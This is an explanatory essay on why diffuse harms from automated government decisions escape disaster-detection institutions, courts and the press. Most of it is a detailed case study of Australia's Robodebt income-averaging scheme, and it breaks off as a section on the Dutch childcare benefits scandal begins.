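# Why diffuse harms from automated systems escape the institutions that detect disasters

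## What a diffuse harm is and how disasters are normally detected

A diffuse harm is harm spread across so many people, places or months that no single event shows its size. When a plane crash kills 150 people, they die in one place at one moment, the crash is national news by evening, and investigators know where to go. Suppose instead that 150 patients die one by one, in different towns over three years, because hospital software ranked them too low on a waiting list. Just as many people have died, but there is no wreckage to examine and no single date on which it happened.

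Governments and companies now leave many decisions about benefits, debts, credit and medical care to computers. A decision is automated if a computer system makes or largely determines it. The system can be as simple as one line of code that compares two income figures and issues a debt notice when they differ, or it can be a model that has learned from millions of past cases which claims look fraudulent. The systems in the best-known welfare cases mostly used written rules. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that kept issuing false debts despite years of warnings, used simple arithmetic.

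Whether a system uses a written rule or a learned model matters less to the people affected than the repetition of its errors. A faulty program can give the same wrong answer thousands of times a week, to everyone who meets its conditions, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes vary from day to day and some favour the claimant. The type of system matters more to whoever has to find the fault. Anyone who has a written rule can read it and may spot the error in an afternoon, but finding a fault in a learned model usually requires comparing its results across many cases.

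### Four forms of diffuse harm

Diffuse harm is mildest for each victim when many people each lose a small amount. A benefits agency that underpays 500,000 people by $40 each has withheld $20 million. Few recipients will check the amount, and fewer still will call the agency about it.

Losses can also be grave and still diffuse, if the victims live far apart. A family that loses its home over a false debt knows how bad the harm is, and a neighbour and a caseworker may know too. But none of them can see that the same thing has happened in 300 other towns, so it looks to them like bad luck or one official's mistake.

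Some harm is visible only in statistics. If a flawed scoring model raised the yearly death rate from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent at a hundred hospitals with 1,000 patients each, a hospital that expected 20 deaths would have about 22. Chance alone typically moves its count by four or five in either direction, so the staff would see nothing unusual. Across all 100,000 patients, the expected 2,000 deaths would become 2,200. Chance typically moves that total by only about 44, so the pooled figures would show the harm plainly. Even then, no family could find out whether its relative was one of the extra 200.

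Finally, harm can arrive late. A wrong entry in a pension record costs the worker nothing until retirement, perhaps twenty years later. The worker notices the error then, but it is very hard to prove because the employer has closed and the payslips are gone. By that time, the same fault has had two decades to spread to other records.

One system can cause minor, severe and delayed harms at the same time. A false debt may be a nuisance to one household and ruin another, and the harm from a refusal of care may not be apparent for a year.

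### What sets a disaster institution in motion

The US National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is an example of detection working well. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Board to investigate every accident involving civil aircraft. It must also investigate major marine casualties, most railway accidents that involve a death or substantial property damage, and pipeline accidents that involve a death, substantial property damage or significant injury to the environment. The Board chooses which highway accidents to investigate.

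The underlying definitions are concrete. Under *§ 830.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an aircraft accident must happen after someone boards intending to fly and before everyone has got off, and it must kill or seriously injure someone or substantially damage the aircraft. A death counts as a fatal injury only if it comes within 30 days of the accident. A hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within seven days makes an injury serious, as does any broken bone except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. Dented skin on the aircraft does not count as substantial damage.

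Because the rules are this precise, the Board steps in after a single passenger death, and nobody has to complain, hire a lawyer or show that anyone was at fault first. But the rules assume an occurrence with a beginning and an end. Even the deadline for the Board's report runs from the date of the accident, and if the report isn't finished within two years, the Board must explain the delay to two committees of Congress. A diffuse harm has no date from which to count those two years.

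One clause of the U.S. Code comes closer, because it lets the Board investigate any other transport accident that it judges catastrophic or that "involves problems of a recurring character". The Board can therefore act on a pattern of accidents even when no single one is large. But it still has to start from a transport accident, so the clause doesn't cover a wrong benefit decision, however many times a computer repeats it.

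EM-DAT, an international disaster database maintained by researchers at the Université Catholique de Louvain in Belgium, covers natural and technological hazards. Its *Entry Criteria* require any one of the following: at least ten deaths, at least 100 people affected, or an emergency declaration or call for international assistance. A faulty debt program could affect 100 people on its first morning, but it would still not fit the database's definition of a disaster. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* describes a disaster as "an unforeseen and often sudden event" and as a situation that overwhelms local capacity. A hundred thousand people who each receive a letter at home do not make up an event of that sort.

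Thresholds also hide small, ordinary disasters. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*, an essay that criticizes the thresholds of ten and 100, describes a village of 90 people where lightning kills nine and the survivors manage with help from nearby. The database would have no entry for this event, even though it killed a tenth of the village. The essay also cites analyses in which many small disasters together outweigh the large ones. EM-DAT doesn't send help, but people who study or plan for disasters rely on records like it. People drafting a law on reporting AI incidents must likewise decide what counts as an incident.

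### What reaches the news

Reporters don't need a statutory trigger to investigate a harm, so in principle the press could cover harms that no agency has a duty to examine. Economists have measured whether it does so for slow disasters.

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters from the EM-DAT database, which occurred in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They checked whether the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN mentioned each disaster between two days before it and 40 days after. They also checked whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, generally the first American agency on the scene, sent relief. The networks covered roughly one disaster in ten, and the office responded to about one in five.

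Worse disasters attract both more news coverage and more aid, so comparing covered with uncovered disasters would not show whether coverage itself brings relief. Eisensee and Strömberg instead used competing news, such as the Olympics, which affects coverage but not victims' need. A disaster during the Games was about five percentage points less likely to reach the news and about six points less likely to receive relief. It needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. Disasters were also less likely to get coverage and relief when broadcasts gave more minutes to their top three stories. For marginally newsworthy disasters, which the networks covered only when little else was going on, coverage raised the chance of relief by an estimated 70 percentage points or so, with a wide standard error of 25. For disasters in general, the effect was probably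 no more than 16 points.

So coverage matters, and slow disasters get little of it. The table shows the share of each type of disaster that the networks covered. It also gives an estimate of how many deaths in each type bring the same coverage as one death in a volcanic disaster, if country, date and number of people affected are equal.

| Type of disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
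|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The last figure is very imprecise. In the regression, the chance of coverage rises by about six percentage points each time deaths multiply by 2.7 (one unit of the natural logarithm). A volcanic disaster's chance of coverage is 64 points higher than that of a food shortage with the same death toll. Closing that gap takes about 10.6 such increases (0.64 ÷ 0.0605), which together multiply deaths by nearly 40,000. An error of ten points in the gap would change the answer about fivefold, and ten points is the standard error on the food-shortage estimate, which is based on only 38 cases. (The paper's introduction gives the figure of 40,000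 for droughts, but the detailed results give 2,395.) The order of the list is more reliable than the ratios, but even the order may partly reflect the method, since a 42-day window suits an earthquake better than a drought with no clear first day.

Another result in the same data is more relevant to automated decisions. When the number of people killed rose tenfold, the chance of television coverage rose by about ten percentage points. When the number of people affected (those injured, homeless or in immediate need of help) rose tenfold, it rose by only three, although relief officials responded about equally to both numbers. A harm that affects half a million people but kills few of them is therefore less likely to be covered on television than one that kills many.

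Eisensee and Strömberg studied American television coverage of foreign disasters in a period that ended in 2002, and a welfare error at home is a different sort of story. They suspect that the media influence foreign policy more than domestic policy, because voters have more first-hand knowledge of what happens at home, but they expect the same mechanisms to operate in fields such as health care and education. They quote Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency, who observed that wars and famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes do. His observation also applies fairly well to debt letters.

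A popular psychological explanation for this neglect is the identifiable victim effect, the supposed tendency of people to give more help to one person whose name, face and story they know than to victims who appear only as a number. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported it in 2007 in a well-known study of charitable donations. If the effect were strong, everyone from editors to ministers would pay less attention to diffuse harms because the victims are presented as statistics.

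The effect has not held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 study in 2023 and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replication attempts, lists theirs as the only attempt and classes it as a failure. The estimated effect explained .000 of the variation in responses, with a 95 per cent confidence interval whose upper limit was .003. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a weak correlation of .05. When Maier and colleagues corrected those data for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to .002. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reported that René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam surveyed research on giving and found that the effect also failed in field experiments and in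 a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

The experiments studied individual donors, so a named victim may still move a minister, and a newspaper may want a human face because it makes a better story. But the better experiments have not shown that people are generally indifferent to statistics, so thresholds and costs are a safer explanation for why diffuse harms persist.

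### From injury to claim

Courts and tribunals wait for someone to bring a case, and most injured people never do. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described three steps that lead to a claim. In naming, a person comes to see an experience as an injury. In blaming, the person decides that someone else is at fault. In claiming, the person asks whoever seems responsible for a remedy. People drop out at every step, so courts see only the cases that remain.

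Real disputes are less orderly than this. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a synthesis of 572 articles that apply or refer to the framework, describes the process as iterative and attributes much of the sorting to the institutions around the injured person and the other people who become involved. This is important for automated decisions because someone who rings a call centre about a false debt and is told that the computer has checked the figures may well go back to thinking that the debt is real.

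Each step has its own obstacle when a computer makes the decision. An official letter with a plausible sum on it does not look like an injury, and an applicant wrongly refused a loan never sees the approval they should have received. People who do suspect a mistake may blame themselves for filling in a form badly. When the harm exists only as a higher rate across a large population, the victims cannot name it, because nothing in any one person's case shows it.

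Contesting a small loss can also cost more than a person can expect to recover. Suppose an agency's computer wrongly charges 100,000 people $300 each. To contest the charge, a person has to find old records, take time off work and pay a fee, at a total cost of $500 that nobody will refund, and has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The expected recovery is 0.8 × $300, or $240, so contesting the charge loses $260 on average. If everyone decides on that basis, the agency keeps $30 million and has no claims on file. In general, a claim is worth bringing only when the loss exceeds the cost divided by the chance of winning, which here is $625.

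Combining the claims can make them worth pursuing. If a class action, one lawsuit on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, costs $2 million in total, each person's share is $20 against the same expected recovery of $240. The individual claims were sound, but each was too small to justify its own lawsuit.

Some people fight on principle, even at a loss. If 1 per cent of the 100,000 do so, they bring 1,000 claims. Spread over two years and 50 local offices, that is less than one claim a month in each office, and each looks like a dispute over $300. The agency can refund all 1,000 claimants for $300,000 and still hold $29.7 million. Its managers can also cite the 1 per cent complaint rate, perhaps sincerely, as evidence that the system is accurate.

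Larger losses are worth more than it costs to claim for them, but the people who suffer them may not have the cash to start. A family whose benefits have stopped may have a strong claim for $20,000 and be unable to pay the first $500 needed to pursue it.

### Three separate failures

A diffuse harm can continue because nobody notices it. The victims believe the decision that harmed them was correct, or the harm would show only in figures that no one has compiled. In such cases the remedy is to look for the harm, for example by checking a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody has challenged.

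A diffuse harm can also continue because nobody adds up the cases. Many claimants, caseworkers and tribunal members each know of one wrong decision, and a tribunal member who overturns one moves on to the next case. Checking more individual cases would help little unless someone pooled the results.

A harm can also continue after it is detected because nobody with the power to stop it acts. Officials may have the complaints, a count of the people harmed and even legal advice that the practice is unlawful, and still keep the system running. Better detection doesn't help in these cases. The remedy has to come from someone who can compel the officials to act or who has the authority to switch the system off.

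These explanations make different predictions about dates and about who knew what. The first signal is the earliest evidence anyone had that a system was causing wrongful harm. The stopping decision is the act by a court, minister, agency or company that ended the practice. The detection lag is the time between the two. A long lag could result from either scattered knowledge or inaction, so its length alone can't distinguish them. Telling them apart also requires knowing who held the signal, what else that person could see, and how large the harm was, per person and in total, while the system kept running.

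## Robodebt in Australia: false debts that survived years of warnings

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2020. A computer compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office, and the government then billed people for benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation.

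A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in 2022, and its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Direct evidence was scarce, so she reconstructed the history from emails, briefs and other documents, which produced an unusually detailed record of who knew what, and when.

### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, so someone who works casual shifts reports earnings every two weeks and receives less benefit when they earn more. Robodebt calculated fortnightly income by dividing the tax office's annual totals evenly across the year.

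The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes a five-step procedure. The computer took a person's employment income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and calculated how far the average exceeded what the person had reported for a given fortnight. The department then invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded back the part of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have cancelled.

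In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She earns nothing in the other 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits only then. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. She correctly reports no income and gets the full amount, so she owes nothing. But the computer divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was out of work. That income would have reduced her benefit by 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100), or A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this produces a false debt of A$5,850, which a 10 per cent penalty raises to A$6,435.

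Her employer reported the correct total for the year, and she reported the correct amount for each fortnight. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, the same calculation would have produced the true debt, leaving the penalty aside. So averaging worked for people with steady wages but failed for students, casual workers and anyone who had a job for only part of the year. Many welfare recipients had incomes of that kind.

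Human Services had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that a compliance officer used to pick out the files with the largest discrepancies and review them by hand, often asking the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, officers stopped doing this, and recipients had to disprove the computer's figure themselves, including for years as far back as 2010–11. If they did not reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed an overpayment. It then deducted money from their current benefits, and it could take their tax refunds or send in debt collectors.

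The department tested the process on 2,600 recipients in May and June 2015, and about 60 per cent never responded, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That was far more than the budget plans had assumed. In the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20, officials used averaging, which they defended as a "last resort", in somewhere between 52 and 66 per cent of debt calculations.

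The law did not allow debts to be based on averaged income alone. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a benefit depends on the person's income in each fortnight, and a yearly average is poor evidence of that unless something else shows that their pay was regular. The officials who proposed the scheme relied on a section of the Act that permits averaging in certain listed circumstances. They weren't lawyers, and the Royal Commission found that they had completely misunderstood the section. The penalty had even less legal support, because charging it required proof that the person had broken the law by failing to report income. The department's lawyers seem to have treated the averaged debt as that proof. The Royal Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption" in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

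### A modest average and some ruinous cases

The scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each, The New Daily (2023) reported. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000, presumably because it includes people who received a false debt and never paid it.

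Some people lost far more than the average of A$2,000. In 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne who had just finished maternity leave, although she had already agreed to a payment plan. She told reporters for Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) that the sum equalled six months' wages and left her unable to pay for medical care for her sick daughter.

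Several people died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. The mothers of two young men gave evidence to the Royal Commission about their sons, and Holmes discussed another death that appeared to have followed a letter sent in 2017. She was confident there had been more. Services Australia, which succeeded Human Services, could not say how many, and Holmes accepted that reliable figures would be hard to gather. The departments reviewed some of the deaths, but only as individual cases. In one of them, the man had told the department in 2015 that he had anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts, and staff should have flagged his file as vulnerable. The department's investigation checked whether staff had followed procedure, but it missed this error. By July 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two deaths that families connected with the scheme,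 but he did not order a review of the scheme.

Robodebt lost the government A$565 million, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion but saved about A$406 million, and it spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up.

### Warnings before the launch

In 2014 officials at Human Services asked colleagues at Social Services about the idea, and they responded negatively. Social Services' own lawyers advised that a debt derived from an annual average might not be consistent with the legislation. Kyrou dates this advice to December 2014. In a test that year, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts were different. That result should have ruled out averaging as a way of establishing what anyone owed, although it doesn't show how large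 the errors were or how many favoured the recipient.

In January 2015 Social Services repeated its objection in writing. Human Services then redrafted its brief to the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, and removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the description of the proposal. It still advised him that the plan would need new legislation, and it forecast 866,857 checks on recipients and savings of roughly A$1 billion. Morrison approved further work on 20 February.

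The proposal went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March 2015 as one of 51 from the same portfolio. By then it no longer included the warning about legislation. Ministers read that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated" and approved the proposal. The scheme began on 1 July 2015, with staff doing much of the work by hand, and the online version followed in the second half of 2016.

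In 2014 the advice was not yet evidence of harm, because nobody had received a false debt. But when the department began sending out averaged debts in July 2015, it already had a test in its files showing that nearly all such debts were wrong, and Social Services had the legal advice. The two departments therefore had the first signal of harm from the day the scheme started.

Some of their staff reached the same conclusion independently. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, noticed that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt correctly. She told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, then her directors, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

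### The press, the Senate and a partial pause

Unlike many diffuse harms, Robodebt reached the news. Criticism grew through December 2016, about five months after the online system went live, and by early January it was, in Holmes's account, deafening. She concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it then.

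One of Human Services' standard lines to reporters was that about 80 per cent of the letters sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics took this to mean that 20 per cent of the letters were wrong, which the department denied. Neither figure measured the real error rate, because the 80 per cent included false debts that the computer had produced by averaging.

Tudge also used information about individual recipients to counter critics in the media, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. He made some changes, including adding a manual step before staff applied an average, but he left averaging in place. From February to August 2017, the department also paused averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review.

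The Senate drew more attention to the scheme but could not end it. A committee opened an inquiry around the start of 2017, and senators questioned officials about appeals at budget hearings in 2018. Another inquiry continued after the scheme had closed. Its final report, the Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), has a section on the deliberate withholding of information and argues for a royal commission.

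### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman handles complaints about federal agencies and can also investigate without a complaint. It opened an investigation of this kind into Robodebt in January 2017. The investigation was one of the best chances to end the scheme, but according to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that both departments had acted to deceive the investigators.

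Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. They knew that the investigation covered legality, that the scheme relied on averaging and that their own lawyers had advised against it, but they did not mention the legal doubts. Within days they had asked one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice for a second opinion, and she wrote that averaging could be lawful as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong, that she most likely knew it was wrong, and that an official had pressured her.

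On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. Staff drafted a reply with both opinions attached, but Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, decided to leave out the 2014 opinion. The omission might have gone unnoticed, but Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, which referred to a change in the law, and the investigators asked about it. On 1 March Social Services sent them both opinions in a single document and explained the contradiction by falsely claiming that Human Services had adjusted the proposal after the first opinion. The department withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the earlier opinion was about the same scheme.

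From March 2017 the Ombudsman's office had a legal opinion that averaging was inconsistent with the Act, but it had been given a false reason to disregard it. The Royal Commission blamed the office as well as the officials who lied to it. The Ombudsman's investigators did not use their power to compel answers or get their own legal advice, and they left legality out of their report. They gave substantial weight to a letter from the secretary of Social Services, Finn Pratt, who assured them that the scheme met legislative requirements. Pratt had not seen the 2014 advice or asked whether any legal advice existed.

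The Ombudsman's report appeared in April 2017 with Pratt's letter as an appendix, and the paused system resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that the Ombudsman determined that the scheme was consistent with legislative and policy requirements, but Holmes found that the Ombudsman had never examined whether it was. The departments cited the report in defence of the scheme whenever anyone challenged it. When Michael Keenan became minister for human services in December 2017, his briefing attributed conclusions to the Ombudsman that the report did not contain.

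Much the same thing happened two years later. In February 2019 a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, sent Human Services a draft of a follow-up report with a section on legality. The department's new secretary, Renée Leon, replied that the legal position was "not uncertain" and asked him to remove the section, citing a court case that was under way. He did. On 27 March government lawyers gave Leon draft advice that the person suing the department had good prospects. She received the Ombudsman's final report two days later and did not correct what she had told him.

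### The tribunal decisions that nobody could read

People who disputed a debt could ask the department to reconsider, up to twice, and could then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for merits review, in which a tribunal member decided the case afresh and could replace the department's decision. In the first tier, members heard welfare cases in private, usually with only the applicant attending, and the tribunal did not publish the results. Either side could appeal a loss to a second tier, which usually published its decisions.

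Kyrou reports that first-tier members questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister gives the first figure as 424 and attributes it to the Royal Commission. Holmes issued a corrected edition of her report four days after the first, which may explain the difference. On either count, members questioned averaging in 79 per cent of the decisions. The decisions that accepted averaging carry less weight than their number suggests because, as The Canberra Times reported, the members who made them had not considered the statutory provisions that bear on its legality.

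The Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018) published figures from a Senate hearing on 416 appeals decided between July 2016 and March 2018. Tribunal members set aside 141 of the debts, varied 10 and left 265 unchanged. The overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that a reviewer reverses, was therefore 34 per cent. This was very different from the Royal Commission's percentage, which covered a longer period and counted members' views on averaging rather than the outcomes of appeals. Anyone who looked only at the overturn rate would have concluded that the department was right about two-thirds of the time.

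Few people reached the tribunal. The 431 and 114 decisions together amount to one for every 700 people who paid. The average debt of A$2,000 was large enough to be worth disputing, so people were probably deterred more by having to find old payslips, by two rounds of internal review and by the belief that the computer must be right.

Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, made the most important decision on 8 March 2017. He had required the department to make submissions on particular legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department didn't attend, and its written response left two of the questions unanswered and didn't address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He told the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain from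 employers. He made four more rulings against the scheme that year.

The department's lawyers found no legal error in the March ruling, and the department did not appeal. It complied in that case and went on averaging in all the others. It justified this by saying that tribunal members did not all agree. But it never told other members about Carney's reasoning, or that it had chosen not to contest it, although the government's rules of conduct in litigation required it to assist the tribunal. An appeal would have taken the question to the tribunal's second tier, and the decision would probably have been published. Carney wrote in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) that closed hearings, unpublished decisions and an apparently deliberate policy of not appealing had led to justice "being administered in secret".

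Legal advice from 2018 suggests that officials deliberately avoided appeals to keep averaging out of public view. In May of that year the tribunal decided another case against the department. A Human Services lawyer recommended against challenging the decision because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. Social Services discontinued an appeal in the case. Officials had sometimes said that they avoided appeals to spare recipients the stress, but Holmes thought one was "entitled to be cynical" about that explanation.

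Elizabeth Bundy, the manager of the appeals branch, gave the Royal Commission a more ordinary explanation. The New Daily reported her evidence that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and a branch of 400 people could not read them all. She hadn't read Carney's. But her branch had compiled summaries of the Robodebt cases, and she sent them to the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, in April and May 2017. The May version included Carney's decision and a note that there were no grounds for an appeal. The department had no system for passing such rulings up to the secretary, and Musolino accepted that she had been responsible for setting one up.

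Cabinet had not renewed Carney's appointment by the time he made the last of his five rulings, in September 2017. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that the government was trying to prevent scrutiny. Carney told ABC News (2023) that if the department had acted on his decisions, there might have been only a few hundred victims. That number is surely too low, because the Ombudsman knew in 2017 that the scheme was affecting tens of thousands of people. But the scheme continued for two years and eight months after the March ruling, so acting on it would have spared a great many people.

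The Administrative Review Council might have connected the individual cases from outside. It monitored federal decision-making and reported to the attorney-general, and its members included the Ombudsman. Crikey points out that the government stopped funding the Council in the 2015–16 budget, the same budget that introduced Robodebt.

### An opinion left in draft

Carney could speak publicly after leaving the tribunal, and in April 2018 he published an article arguing that the debts had no legal basis. Officials in both departments read it. Leon, who was fairly new at Human Services, asked Musolino more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino told her it was. The Royal Commission found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for that answer, and that honest advice would have raised the question of why she had not given it a year earlier.

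Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017. Her first request for outside advice was refused. In July 2018 a more senior official agreed, and on 14 August the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft opinion that the averaging was impermissible. The department paid for the opinion but never had it finalised. Lumley kept asking about it, and in December she learned that nobody was acting on it. Campbell, who had run Human Services when the scheme began, was by then secretary of Social Services. Holmes suggested that the official in charge of the opinion may have hesitated because it would be so awkward for Campbell. More than a year later the government was still raising unlawful debts on a large scale.

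### Six referrals and two findings of corruption

In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal watchdog. The watchdog decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals. The investigation he recommended, Operation Myrtleford, began in April 2025. Its staff heard the six and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 days, and the watchdog published the results on 11 March 2026.

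| Person and post at the time | Royal Commission, sealed chapter (2023) | Operation Myrtleford (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Helped word the Cabinet proposal that hid averaging, and did nothing to correct it | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
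| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knowingly took part in misleading Cabinet; stopped a request for legal advice; told consultants not to deliver a critical report | No corrupt conduct |
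| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Understood that the proposal relied on averaging despite a legal warning; may have known that it misled Cabinet | No corrupt conduct |

The watchdog had to decide whether each person's conduct met a statutory definition of corruption, so its four clearances do not necessarily contradict Holmes's factual findings. But the two inquiries did disagree about Morrison. Holmes found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question. The watchdog blamed the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading, Canberra Daily reported. Morrison welcomed this finding and told AAP that ministers must be able to rely on what their departments tell them.

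Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The watchdog makes findings on the balance of probabilities, and some of the most important admissions came from evidence given under compulsion, which a criminal court could not hear. The remaining evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The government released the sealed chapter the next day, two years and eight months after Holmes had delivered it.

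### How the scheme stopped

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review a debt the department had raised against her. Unlike a first-tier tribunal case, this one could produce a public judgment on whether averaging was lawful. Within days of her application the department recalculated her debt, and it kept trying to stop the court from reaching that question. Deanna Amato filed a similar case on 6 June, and the government responded with similar tactics.

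The cases nevertheless forced the department to get advice that it could not ignore. In their draft opinion of March 2019, government lawyers had recommended asking senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the scheme as a whole. The department took five months to prepare and send the request. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September and confirmed that averaging did not comply with the law. In October another barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence against Amato.

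Even then, Leon took five weeks to give the opinion to her minister, Stuart Robert, and Social Services received it only on 7 November. The next day Robert instructed her to stop using averaged tax data to raise debts. This stopping decision came four years and four months after the scheme began and nearly five years after the first legal advice. Robert announced the change on 19 November. The Federal Court also found the scheme unlawful late that year, and the government closed what was left of it on 30 June 2020.

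Of the three ways a diffuse harm can persist, failure to notice fits this history worst. Government lawyers saw the problem in 2014, compliance staff and tribunal members in 2016, and reporters by the end of that year. Many recipients probably never realised their debts were false, which kept appeals rare and made the scheme more profitable. But the government did not depend on recipients to learn of the problem.

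The failure to add up the cases explains somewhat more. A tribunal member who set aside one debt could not look up how many colleagues had done the same, and the departments treated each death separately. But Human Services had its own summaries of the tribunal cases by April 2017.

The main failure was inaction by people who had the evidence and either the power to act on it or a duty to tell someone who did. Between 2014 and 2019, Social Services' lawyers, Carney, Clayton Utz and the Solicitor-General all found that averaging alone could not justify a debt, but only the Solicitor-General's opinion had any effect. His rank must have helped, but the department would not have asked for his opinion without the court cases. However, the Cabinet committee and the Ombudsman lacked facts that officials had kept from them. Better collection of complaints would not have solved this, since the reports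 would have gone to the same officials. Publishing the tribunal's decisions might have, because lawyers, journalists and other tribunal members could then have read them.

### Refunds and compensation

Katherine Prygodicz and others started a class action on the day of Robert's announcement. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.8 billion, according to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, money the government had never had a right to. Victims also received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022.

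The court approved that first settlement in 2021, before the Royal Commission had uncovered what officials knew, as SBS notes. The victims' lawyers, Gordon Legal, appealed in September 2024, and the government settled again instead of defending the appeal. The Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. It is the largest class action settlement in Australian history and provides another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. Information Age puts compensation from the two settlements at A$587 million, and the victims' lawyers estimate that refunds, cancelled debts and compensation together could exceed A$2.4 billion.

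Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who ask for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the first averaged debts.

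## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, the tax office ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay large sums of childcare benefit. Many had made only small paperwork mistakes, and some had made none. The debts came mostly from a rule that turned any shortfall into a debt for the whole year, whereas Robodebt's came from bad arithmetic. The country's highest administrative court upheld the Dutch rule until October 2019.

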